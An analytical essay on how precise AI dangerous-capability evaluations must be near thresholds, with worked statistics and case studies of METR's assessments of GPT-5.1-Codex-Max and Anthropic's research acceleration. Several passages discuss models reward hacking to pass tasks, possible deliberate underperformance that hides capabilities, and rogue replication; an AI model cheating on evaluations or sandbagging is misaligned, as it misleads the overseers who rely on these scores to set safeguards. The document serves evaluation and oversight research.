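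A proxy can also overstate a capability. METR's time horizons have relied on tasks that a program can grade, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations in its November update, and its staff found none of them useful. For a threshold about automating research, a horizon from gradable tasks may therefore be too high. This error makes a false alarm more likely and a missed crossing less likely, and it belongs in the bound for inflated scores.

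### Choosing b without a measurement

Far from a threshold, evaluators can use fewer tasks and repeated runs, because k·u can be large without changing the verdict, but they can't cut back in the same way on elicitation or on checking that the test measures the right thing. If a model solves none of 40 hacking tasks, the exact 95% upper bound on its success rate in that test is about 7%, so only a bias of 43 points or more could put it over a 50% threshold. The evaluators don't need to know whether the bias b is 5 points or 20, but they do need to rule out 45, which a broken tool or a habit of refusing could easily produce. A developer with a fixed budget should usually spend it on finding and fixing such problems in 40 tasks before paying for 400.

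Reading the failed runs is often the easiest way to get a bound. In the example with 12 successes in 40 tasks, suppose the evaluators read the 28 failures and find 4 that a better setup might have avoided. If all 4 would have been successes, b from this source is 10 points. The margin needed is then 10 + 11.9 = 21.9 points, but the actual margin is 20. About 20 more tasks would probably be enough, since with 60 tasks and the same proportions the margin needed falls to 19.7 points. If they had found 8 such failures, b would have been 20 points, the whole actual margin, and they would have had to fix the setup and test again.

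Evaluators can also increase the effort in steps on a small set of tasks, first with better prompts, then more attempts, then extra training, and measure how many points each step adds. If the last two steps added 6 points and 1 point, a b of a few points is defensible. If they added 6 and 7, the evaluators have not yet found the model's limit. METR's robustness checks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025 served a similar purpose. For deliberate underperformance, Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors train a model to bring out abilities its developer may have obscured, which is similar to the method that worked for Taylor and colleagues.

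The largest gap seen in earlier models between a proxy and a better measure gives a rough estimate of the proxy's error. This estimate is only a starting point, because a new training method can produce a larger gap. Before reinforcement learning produced o1 and o3, nobody could have predicted a gap of 22 points from the earlier losses.

None of these methods proves that b is large enough, so b is always partly an assumption. Wu and colleagues show that, without assumptions about how the model works, no feasible number of tests can in general confirm a claim about every task in a large family, rather than about the average. A model's failures may be concentrated in the few tasks that nobody tried, and evaluators may likewise never try the one prompt that brings out an ability.

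When evaluators can't defend any particular b, they can work backwards and calculate how large the bias would have to be to change the verdict:

tipping bias = margin − k·u.

For the model that solved 12 of 40 tasks, the bias needed to change the conclusion is 20 − 11.9, or about 8 points. Four wrongly failed tasks would exceed that, because they would lower the score by 10 points. For the model that solved 3,000 of 10,000, the bias needed is about 19 points. Readers who know the field can judge whether a bias of that size is plausible, even if the evaluators prefer not to estimate it. An elicitation gap of 7 points, like the one for Claude Opus 4, would be nearly as large as the first figure and about a third of the second.

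## From a quick screen to a test aimed at the threshold

All these calculations depend on the margin, which evaluators can only estimate by testing the model. The advice to match a test's precision to the margin can therefore look circular, because evaluators would need the test's result to decide how large the test should be.

Evaluators can avoid the circle by testing in stages. If the margin is wide, a small test is enough to show it, and they need no more precision. If the interval from the small test includes the threshold, the margin may be narrow, and they can plan a more precise test.

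### A screen of 20 tasks and a follow-up of 300

Suppose the developer with the 50% threshold for hacking tasks starts with a screen of 20 independent tasks. If the model solves 5 or fewer, the evaluators clear it. If it solves 15 or more, they judge that it has crossed the threshold. If it solves 6 to 14, they test it on 300 new tasks and count all 320 results together. They then clear the model if it has solved 142 or fewer, about 44%, and otherwise treat it as having crossed the threshold.

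One model solves 2 of the 20 tasks in the screen. The exact 95% interval for its success rate runs from 1% to 32%. This is an imprecise estimate, but the whole interval is below 50%, so testing stops. Another model solves 9 of the 20, with an interval from 23% to 68%, and goes on to the follow-up. If it solves 122 of the 300 further tasks, its total is 131 of 320, or 41%, and the evaluators clear it. If it solves 146 of them, its total is 155 of 320, or 48%, and they apply the stronger safeguards.

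Each stage gives a dangerous model another chance to pass by luck, so the evaluators have to split the error rate they tolerate between the two stages. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% solves 5 or fewer of 20 tasks in 2.1% of screens, and 142 or fewer of 320 in about 2.5% of full tests. The evaluators therefore clear such a model at most 4.6% of the time. If they had allowed 5% at each stage, the total could have approached 10%.

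| True success rate | Chance that the screen is enough | Average number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 23 |
| 20% | 80% | 79 |
| 30% | 42% | 195 |
| 40% | 13% | 282 |
| 50% | 4% | 308 |

By the sample-size formula, a single test needs 266 tasks to be as reliable as testing in stages for a model at 40%, and it uses all 266 however weak the model turns out to be. Testing in stages uses up to 54 more tasks than that for a model close to the threshold, but over 240 fewer for most models at 10%. A developer that expects its next model to be near the threshold may as well skip the screen.

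Evaluators tend to put little effort into elicitation for quick screens, which limits what they can conclude. For the model that solved 2 of 20 tasks, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 28%, so the verdict would still hold with a systematic error of about 22 points. For a model that solved 5 of 20, the bound is 46%, and an error of little more than 4 points could change the verdict. Evaluators who have not yet checked their tools should clear a model on the screen alone only if it solves perhaps 2 tasks or fewer.

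### How developers and evaluators stage their tests

In 2024, METR published version 0.1 of an example protocol for testing whether a model could cause serious harm autonomously. METR designed it for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars. It recommended very conservative thresholds for this first evaluation because the results were uncertain and a developer could fairly easily pause to gather more information. If a model reached a threshold, the developer would usually pause and build a more thorough evaluation before spending heavily on protection against a risk that might not exist.

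The protocol sorted tasks into levels, each covering a fourfold range of human completion times. The sum of a model's average success rates at each level, L, gave a horizon of 4ᴸ/60 hours. If the horizon was below 1 hour, METR thought a catastrophic risk of more than 0.1% was unlikely, even if the developer then scaled the model up fourfold.

METR calculates time horizons differently now, but its later figures show roughly when models reached that level. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, a horizon of 60 minutes (95% interval 32 to 106). It gives OpenAI's o3, released two months later, a horizon of 121 minutes (74 to 201). Claude 3.7 Sonnet is borderline for a 1-hour threshold, and o3 is clearly above it.

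If the 95% interval still included the threshold after one run of every task, the protocol also required evaluators to either treat the model as above the threshold or run all the tasks again. They could repeat this until the interval was entirely below the threshold, correcting for the repeated checks.

However, running the same tasks again often adds little. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, an AI's repeated runs of a METR task either all succeeded or all failed. They would have expected about 60% if the runs had been independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a similar pattern for GPT-5. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, near its horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always solved about a third, always failed another third and was inconsistent on the rest. If the threshold refers to a wider class of tasks, a follow-up should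 therefore use new tasks where possible.

New tasks bring a different risk. METR warned that a developer under pressure could design the improved evaluation to get the result it wanted, and asked for independent experts to examine any such change. Writing the follow-up evaluation before running the screen would remove much of the temptation to do this.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has two stages. The first uses scalable evaluations, which are automated tests that measure proxies for a dangerous capability. OpenAI decides in advance what score would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. The second uses deep dives, which provide evidence that takes longer and costs more to collect, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies.

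Under Anthropic's policy of October 2024, a new model needed a comprehensive assessment only if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. A model qualified if automated tests suggested at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. This kind of trigger measures distance from the last assessed model, not from the threshold. It is safe only if the last full assessment found a margin below the threshold larger than the capability a new model could gain without setting off the trigger. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and version 3.4 relies mainly on risk reports.

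### Which tasks are most informative

The follow-up in the example drew its 300 tasks at random from the whole class. Evaluators who know how hard each task is can manage with fewer, because a test is more precise at some levels of ability than at others.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, describes this with an item response curve. The curve gives the chance that a test-taker of ability θ solves a particular item:

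P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d))),

where d is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability, and a is its discrimination, which determines how steeply the curve rises. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The item's information at θ is

I(θ) = a² P(θ)(1 − P(θ)),

which is greatest when P(θ) is 50%. If the items are independent, their information adds up to the test information, and the conditional standard error is one divided by its square root:

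SE(θ) = 1 / √(Σ I(θ)).

The error is "conditional" because it applies to test-takers at one ability level. The table gives the number of equally difficult tasks needed to reduce it to 0.3 for a model exactly at the threshold, if a is 1.

| How much easier the tasks are than the threshold level | Success rate of a model at the threshold | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45 |
| 1 | 73% | 57 |
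| 2 | 88% | 106 |
| 3 | 95% | 246 |
| 4 | 98% | 630 |

Tasks that are too hard are as uninformative as tasks that are too easy by the same amount. A model slightly below the threshold and one slightly above it will both solve nearly all the very easy tasks and fail nearly all the very hard ones. Their results differ most on tasks that each solves about half the time.

Ability is measured most precisely at a score of 50%, even though the standard uncertainty of the success rate, given earlier as √(P(1 − P)/n), is largest there. This uncertainty is in percentage points, and a percentage point represents a much larger difference in ability near 100% than near 50%. Dividing this uncertainty by the slope of the response curve, aP(1 − P), gives the conditional standard error in units of ability. With 40 equally difficult tasks and a equal to 1, a score of 50% has an error of 7.9 points, or 0.32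 units of ability. A score of 95% has an error of 3.4 points, or 0.73 units.

Most benchmarks contain tasks of widely varying difficulty. Suppose 100 tasks range evenly from 5 units below the threshold to 5 units above it. For a model at the threshold, this mixed set gives a standard error of 0.32, compared with 0.20 for an aimed test with all 100 tasks at the threshold. The mixed set would need about 250 tasks to reach 0.20. For a model 4 units above the threshold, the mixed set is more precise, with an error of 0.37 against 0.75. But the aimed test would still place this model on the right side of the threshold, because 4 units is more than five times the test's standard error. A mixed set is better for tracking progress or for testing against several thresholds at once, and a developer that already has one can use it as a screen.

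Aiming a test at the threshold has drawbacks. The evaluators have to work out which ability corresponds to the threshold, here the ability at which a model would solve half the class of hacking tasks. They also need the difficulty of each task, which they can estimate from other models' results. The share of selected tasks that a model solves no longer estimates its success rate on the whole class, so they have to convert it using the fitted curves. If a model is unusually good at one kind of hacking and poor at another, a single ability figure describes it badly, and the result has a systematic error that random sampling would have avoided.

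METR's time horizons are an application of the same theory, as Nguyen and Fithian explain. In the version they use as a baseline, the chance p that an AI completes a task of human length t follows

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where α is the AI's ability and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 50% gives a horizon of 2 to the power α/β. Human time takes the place of difficulty here, so evaluators with a threshold of 8 hours would look for tasks of about 8 hours. That works reasonably well for METR's software tasks taken as a whole. For video-understanding tasks, though, METR found only a weak relation between human time and AI success, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study with a similar result for a broad range of economically relevant work. In those fields, evaluators who chose tasks by human time would often choose the wrong ones.

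### Error at the cut score

An exam with a pass mark requires the same kind of decision as a capability threshold. Examiners often summarise an exam's precision with one figure for all candidates, which can look good because the candidates differ so widely. That figure may be a poor guide to precision near the pass mark, where measurement error could reverse a candidate's result. Three American professional associations therefore call for standard errors near each cut score in their standards for educational and psychological testing.

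AI evaluators could do the same. The conditional standard error at the threshold depends on the tasks and not on the model under test, so once evaluators have estimated the response curves, they can calculate it before running a new model. If the error is too large for the test to settle a close case, they can first write more tasks near the threshold's difficulty.

### When models outgrow a test

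A benchmark is saturated when the strongest models solve nearly all of it. Its standard error for those models is then large, as in the last rows of the table of task difficulties. In a toy model of the Epoch Capabilities Index and the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, an AI that scores 50% on that tier has an estimated index score of 161.6, give or take 0.75 points. An AI that scores 95% has an estimated index score of 176, give or take 4. A threshold 4 points above each AI's estimate would be more than five standard uncertainties away for the first AI but only one for the second.

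The toy model assumes that scores are equally noisy at every level. In practice they vary less near 100%, so the model's estimate of 4 points of uncertainty there is probably too high. If the noise shrank as it does for independent tasks, the uncertainty near 100% would be about 1.7 points, still more than double the mid-range figure.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* update of January 2026 provides real results for comparison. It enlarged the task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. The table compares the 95% intervals for three models, in minutes.

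| Model | Earlier suite | Enlarged suite | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28 to 94 | 32 to 106 | 3.4, then 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 68 to 281 | 117 to 480 | 4.1, then 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 110 to 1,268 | 170 to 729 | 11.5, then 4.3 |

The larger suite hardly narrowed the intervals for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, but it narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about 5 hours, by 40% on a logarithmic scale. With the old mix of tasks, METR would have needed nearly three times as many to get that improvement, but it increased the number by only a third. METR also repaired and removed faulty tasks, which may explain some of the gain, but the longer tasks are the most likely explanation.

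Changing the tasks also moved the estimates. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, so the best estimate would have passed a 3-hour threshold without any change in the model. Both intervals include 3 hours, so an evaluator who looked at them would have called the result borderline each time. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Evaluators who add tasks near a threshold should watch for the same effect.

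The enlarged suite was soon too easy to measure new models precisely. By February 2026, its interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. When METR added that model to its chart on 8 May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

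The upper ends of these intervals rest on very little evidence. Cotra counts 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, leaving only five that it never solved. Nguyen and Fithian put the longest tasks at about 30 hours, so an upper limit of 55 or 66 hours comes from extrapolating the fitted curve past every task in the suite. METR had already said it would be surprised if Opus 4.5, whose first interval reached 21 hours, had a true horizon above 20 hours.

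The estimate may also be too high near the ceiling. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for noise in the human times might lower the 50% horizon of the most capable models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction. A 30% reduction would lower Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to a little over 8.

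How much saturation matters for a decision depends on where the threshold is. If the threshold is 2 hours, the interval for Opus 4.6 is entirely above it, and the missing long tasks make no difference. If the threshold is 24 hours, the result is borderline, and the evaluators need tasks of around 24 hours because rerunning the same suite will hardly help.

In the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, Newsroom America reports. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Forty hours is well past the point at which METR had called its earlier measurements unreliable. The updated suite should be able to test thresholds of a day or two of expert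 work, which the old one could not test properly.

The human times are a weaker part of the new suite because most are estimates. Even in January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks. Timing four experts on a 40-hour task takes 160 hours of work, so 45 such tasks would take 7,200 hours. Nguyen and Fithian also point out that beyond 30 hours there may be another stretch, like the one between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for models.

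For work that requires judgement, METR has only a few tasks and grades the results in words. Faisal reports that on the task of designing new evaluations, every model was "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar". That result is close enough to an automated-research threshold to justify a follow-up, but METR would first have to write more tasks of this kind.

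## Two assessments compared, one far from its threshold and one at it

Two of METR's assessments of how close AI is to automating AI research differ greatly in how near the result was to a threshold. In November 2025, METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, and a very rough estimate was enough to conclude that the risk was low. In November 2026, it made a more precise estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, but the result nearly equalled the threshold in Anthropic's policy, and people still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed it.

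### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025

METR tested the model over two weeks to find out whether it, or anything OpenAI might develop from it in the next six months, could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. It also considered rogue replication, in which an AI system acquires and keeps the resources to run without human control.

The model attempted 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, security and similar fields. METR estimated its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The upper end is 4.7 times the lower end, mostly because the estimate depends on which tasks were sampled. GPT-5, the previous model, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The increase was in line with earlier progress, in which horizons had doubled every four to seven months.

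To allow for six months of further progress, METR used a bootstrap, repeating the calculation on many random resamples of its data. Each resample gave a horizon for the model and a growth rate for OpenAI's models over the previous years, and METR projected the horizon forward at that rate. It started each projection 60 days early, in case OpenAI had been using a similar model internally before the release. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, the value that only one in forty exceeded. For April 2026 this was 13 hours 25 minutes.

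METR believed that most other ways of extrapolating the trend would also give an upper limit below 20 hours. It therefore considered a model with a 20-hour horizon, and judged that even such a model would be too weak to pose the risks it was studying. This meant METR only had to argue that the danger threshold was above 20 hours, without locating it exactly.

That argument relied on judgement. A model with a 20-hour horizon would still fail about half of all 20-hour tasks, and METR expected its horizon for 80% success to be about a quarter as long. A tenfold speed-up would require automating almost all engineering, because checking and correcting AI-written code in detail probably takes a person more than a tenth of the time they would need to write it themselves. METR had also seen AI agents do worse in real work than on its tasks. In its study of early 2025, experienced programmers gained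 little or nothing from agents that already had horizons of about an hour.

Horizons are compared by ratio, so the margin between METR's estimate of 2.7 hours and the 20-hour threshold is the natural logarithm of 20/2.7, or 2.00. Each end of the interval differs from the estimate by a factor of 2.16, so u is ln(2.16)/1.96, or 0.39. Dividing the margin by u gives a standardised margin, z, of about 5.1. The forecast for April 2026 was closer to the threshold, since its upper limit was only a factor of 1.5 below 20 hours.

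### Checks that moved the estimate

METR checked whether it had underestimated the model. It read many of the failed runs and found seven faulty tasks, for example because the instructions were ambiguous. It also looked for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score by cheating. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and human reviewers confirmed cheating in 14, which METR counted as failures.

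The table gives the horizon under different treatments of these runs and tasks. METR did not recalculate its forecast for each treatment, so the last column is a rough estimate, made by raising the forecast's upper limit by the same proportion as the horizon.

| Treatment | Horizon | Upper limit for April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 2 h 42 min | 13 h 25 min |
| Without the seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min | about 17 h |
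| Counting reward hacks as successes | 3 h 50 min | about 19 h |
| Both changes | 5 h 15 min | about 26 h |

Even with both changes, the 95% interval for the model ended at 17.4 hours, so METR's verdict on that model would not have changed. The forecast was less secure, because the same changes would have pushed its upper limit past 20 hours. But that result counts obvious cheating as success. Removing faulty tasks also biases the estimate upwards, because METR looked for faults only in failed runs. The 17-hour figure is therefore a more reasonable cautious estimate than the 26-hour one.

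Errors in the human completion times could matter more. If every time were off in the same direction by the factor of 2.3 discussed earlier, the upper limit of the forecast could reach 31 hours. The verdict on future models therefore depended heavily on METR's judgement that a 20-hour horizon was well short of dangerous.

METR had a little direct evidence at that level from two tasks that would take a skilled programmer over 20 hours: writing a program that tells users when and where to stargaze, and building a text-based adventure game. The final model and an earlier version made ten attempts, five at each task, and all of them failed. Two tasks are too few to show much about 20-hour tasks in general, but the result fits the estimate.

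METR could not check everything that might have hidden a much higher capability, so it asked OpenAI for assurances. OpenAI replied that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said that it had shared any techniques and internal tools known to improve performance drastically, and that it knew of no evidence contradicting the main results. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. It also read 81 transcripts of the model's reasoning and found no sign of deliberate underperformance, but considered this weak evidence.

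These assurances limited how large the bias could be. The model itself could reach 20 hours only if METR had underestimated it by a factor of 3.4 on top of the random error, and OpenAI would probably have known about an error that large. OpenAI could not give the same assurance about future discoveries, and METR warned that an exceptional algorithmic advance or a very large increase in computing power could break the trend. METR had been making such forecasts for only about eight months.

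### What METR measured by spring 2026

OpenAI's models stayed within the forecast. In April 2026, Smith reported on the news site gentic.news that METR had measured a horizon of about 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4, less than half the upper limit. By then METR had switched to a larger set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, so GPT-5.4 would probably have scored lower on the old set. One result below a 97.5th percentile is a weak test of a forecast, but this one matches what METR expected.

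Anthropic's models advanced faster. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours by February 2026, and the interval for the early Claude Mythos Preview that METR added to its chart in May included the 20-hour level. METR's forecast was only for OpenAI, so these results don't contradict it. But a government that had applied the forecast to the whole industry would have had a borderline result within six months.

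The treatment of cheating also became far more important. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes METR's evaluation of another OpenAI model that June.

| Model | Cheating counted as failure | Cheating counted as success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 hours | 3.8 hours | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | about 13 hours | 2.3 |
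| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | over 270 hours | over 24 |

The last figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its test, but GPT-5.6 Sol's result was below 20 hours under one scoring rule and above that under the other. An evaluator who found in November 2025 that the scoring rule didn't matter would have been wrong to assume the same seven months later.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

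The threshold in Anthropic's policy is a rate of progress double what the company would otherwise expect, and double the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to still faster progress.

An earlier version of the policy could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity, but in April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling progress in capabilities. The difference is large because progress also depends on computing power. Cotra estimates it with a simple model in which better algorithms and more training compute both improve capabilities. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need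 compute for experiments. If labour and experiments are equally important, the rate of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times because new ideas get harder to find, but considers the figure very uncertain.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly calculates that a fourfold speed-up of labour gives about 1.75 times the progress. Redwood also doubts that Anthropic's staff had gained that much by April 2026. Staff reports of their own productivity are unreliable in any case. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

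### METR's estimate of about two

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR then investigated from inside Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models for the work.

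Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not be surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR calculated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 with other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of those alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

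When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thought the gap might exist because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

Anthropic had looked at the same question in August. Its public risk report described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. From one indicator in the private version, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because the 0.03 gap between 1.97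 and two was far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

### The margin on a log scale

To calculate z for Anthropic, we would normally need an interval with a known confidence level, but METR's range from 1.3 to 3 doesn't have one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls it a confidence interval, but METR presented it as a judgement about which values would not be surprising. On a log scale, u would be 0.21 if it were a 95% interval and 0.33 if it were an 80% interval. Either way, z is about zero, because METR's central estimate of about two is close to the threshold.

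The index does have a 95% interval, from 1.5 to 2.8. Its width on a log scale is ln(2.8/1.5), or 0.62, which gives a u of 0.16. The margin between the estimate of 1.9 and the threshold of 2 is ln(2/1.9), or 0.05, so z is about 0.3. With normal errors and a flat prior, the chance that the true figure is at least 2 is about 37%. Even this small margin is doubtful, because the interval isn't symmetrical around the estimate on a log scale. Its midpoint is 2.05, which is above the threshold.

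| | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Acceleration at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 2.7 hours | 1.9 times |
| Level to compare it with | 20 hours | 2 times |
| 95% interval | 1.25 to 5.8 hours | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Upper end divided by lower end | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| Margin on a log scale | 2.00 | 0.05 |
| u on a log scale | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| z | 5.1 | 0.3 |

The interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max spanned a factor of nearly five, which was narrow enough because the 20-hour level was more than seven times the estimate. In Anthropic's case, the estimate is within about 5% of the threshold, so neither the interval for the index, which spans a factor of less than two, nor METR's wider judgement, which spans a factor of 2.3, is narrow enough.

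Suppose the estimate stayed at 1.9 and evaluators tolerated a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that Anthropic was below the threshold. They would need a u of at most 0.05/1.64, or 0.03, about a fifth of its present value. The 95% interval would then run from about 1.79 to 2.02. If all the uncertainty were random error in the benchmark scores, reducing u this much would require about 26 times as many independent tasks. With an estimate of 1.97, the interval would have to be about 17 times narrower than it is now, and that would require about 300 times as many tasks.

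Adding tasks would not reduce the differences between analyses. The highest alternative estimate, 2.9, differs from 1.9 by 0.42 on a log scale, about eight times the margin. If evaluators used that difference as the bias bound b, they could not conclude that Anthropic was below the threshold, even with zero random error.

### Why more data might not settle it

The result depends on which earlier period Anthropic's progress is compared with. METR used March 2024 to October 2025, while Cotra describes a comparison with the preceding twelve months. The first version of this threshold, in February 2026, referred to AI progress between 2018 and 2024. The current policy specifies the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly, but doesn't give dates or define "significantly".

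Small changes to this baseline can change the verdict. If the appropriate earlier rate were 5% lower than METR's, the estimate of 1.9 would become 2.0. If Anthropic's fastest three generations had progressed 20% faster than METR's baseline, it would become 1.6. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later acceleration look larger than it was. But if AI was already helping significantly in 2025, the last part of METR's baseline may be too fast.

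As Anthropic develops more models, it should become easier to tell whether progress has permanently accelerated or merely jumped once. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could see a jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Adding recent internal models weakened that explanation and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, shows that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits METR's graph quite well.

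The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish, because nobody can observe how Anthropic would have progressed over the same year without AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

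Anthropic's policy requires only that a substantial contribution from AI be plausible, and METR's 80% easily meets that standard. A stricter reader might want AI alone to double the rate of progress. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the total rate would have to be 2.25 times the earlier one, because AI would contribute 1 of the extra 1.25. The estimate of 1.9 is close to the threshold on the first reading and clearly below it on the second, though its interval still includes 2.25.

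Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from resolving these questions. The company redacted the information on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and identify where they depended on redacted evidence. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check.

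Publishing all the evidence might not settle the matter. METR saw the redacted evidence and still considered any value from about 1.3 to 3 unsurprising. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

Published assessments differ on whether Anthropic has met the threshold. The policy makes such disagreement possible because it counts progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed. In the filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had not seen the redacted evidence, concluded on 6 November that the company had already crossed it. METR, in its review of the August risk report, thought it plausible that the July models had crossed it.

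If only observed progress counts, Cotra's conclusion is about as likely to be wrong as right, based on the public numbers. It's more convincing if expected progress counts too, because, as Lorica notes, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A precautionary rule would treat the threshold as crossed either way.

Crossing the threshold would change less for Anthropic than one might expect from the dispute. By April 2026 it had already launched the ambitious security projects that its policy lists for this threshold. Crossing it would also require outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, and METR has already reviewed the automated research section of the August report.

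## Moving models, vague thresholds and other uses of a result

METR's 20-hour level was more than seven times GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon, but METR's forecast for OpenAI's models six months later was within a factor of 1.5 of that level. Evaluators can use today's margin to decide how precise a test of today's model must be. The margin is a poorer guide if the verdict has to last, if the threshold is vague, or if the result will be used for another purpose.

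### How long a margin lasts

New models use up the margin that older ones left. If a capability doubles every D months and the threshold is r times the latest estimate, the margin lasts

D · log₂(r) months.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced time horizons, estimated that they double about every seven months. The latest estimate, from the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, is every 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase in a year.

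| Threshold divided by estimate | Lifetime if D is 7 months | Lifetime if D is 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 months | 4 months |
| 4 | 14 months | 7 months |
| 8 | 21 months | 11 months |
| 20 | 30 months | 16 months |

The result becomes borderline when the upper end of the interval reaches the threshold, which happens before the best estimate does. If the upper end is s times the estimate, this takes D · log₂(r/s) months. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, s was 2.16, so at the faster doubling time an eightfold margin stays clear for 6.8 months. Four times as many independent tasks would halve the interval on a log scale and extend this to 8.8 months. Testing the next model when it arrives would usually be a better use of the money than adding that many tasks to gain two months.

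Success rates follow an S-shaped curve, so the calculation for the hacking test is slightly different. Suppose a model's horizon for 80% success is a quarter of its horizon for 50%, as METR expected for a 20-hour model, and the hacking tasks are all about equally long. Then the odds of success, p/(1 − p), double whenever the horizon doubles. If hacking ability grows as fast as METR's horizons, a developer will take about 4.4 months to go from a model that solves 30% of the tasks to one that solves 50%.

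If the verdict has to hold for three months, the evaluators should therefore compare today's score with 36%, because a score of 36% today will have grown to 50% by then. For a model at 30%, the margin shrinks from 20 points to 6, and a reliable test needs about 660 tasks instead of 63. If the verdict has to hold for six months, the threshold for today's score is 24%, which the model has already passed. Adding tasks can't help in that case, so the developer has to test again sooner or start preparing the safeguards.

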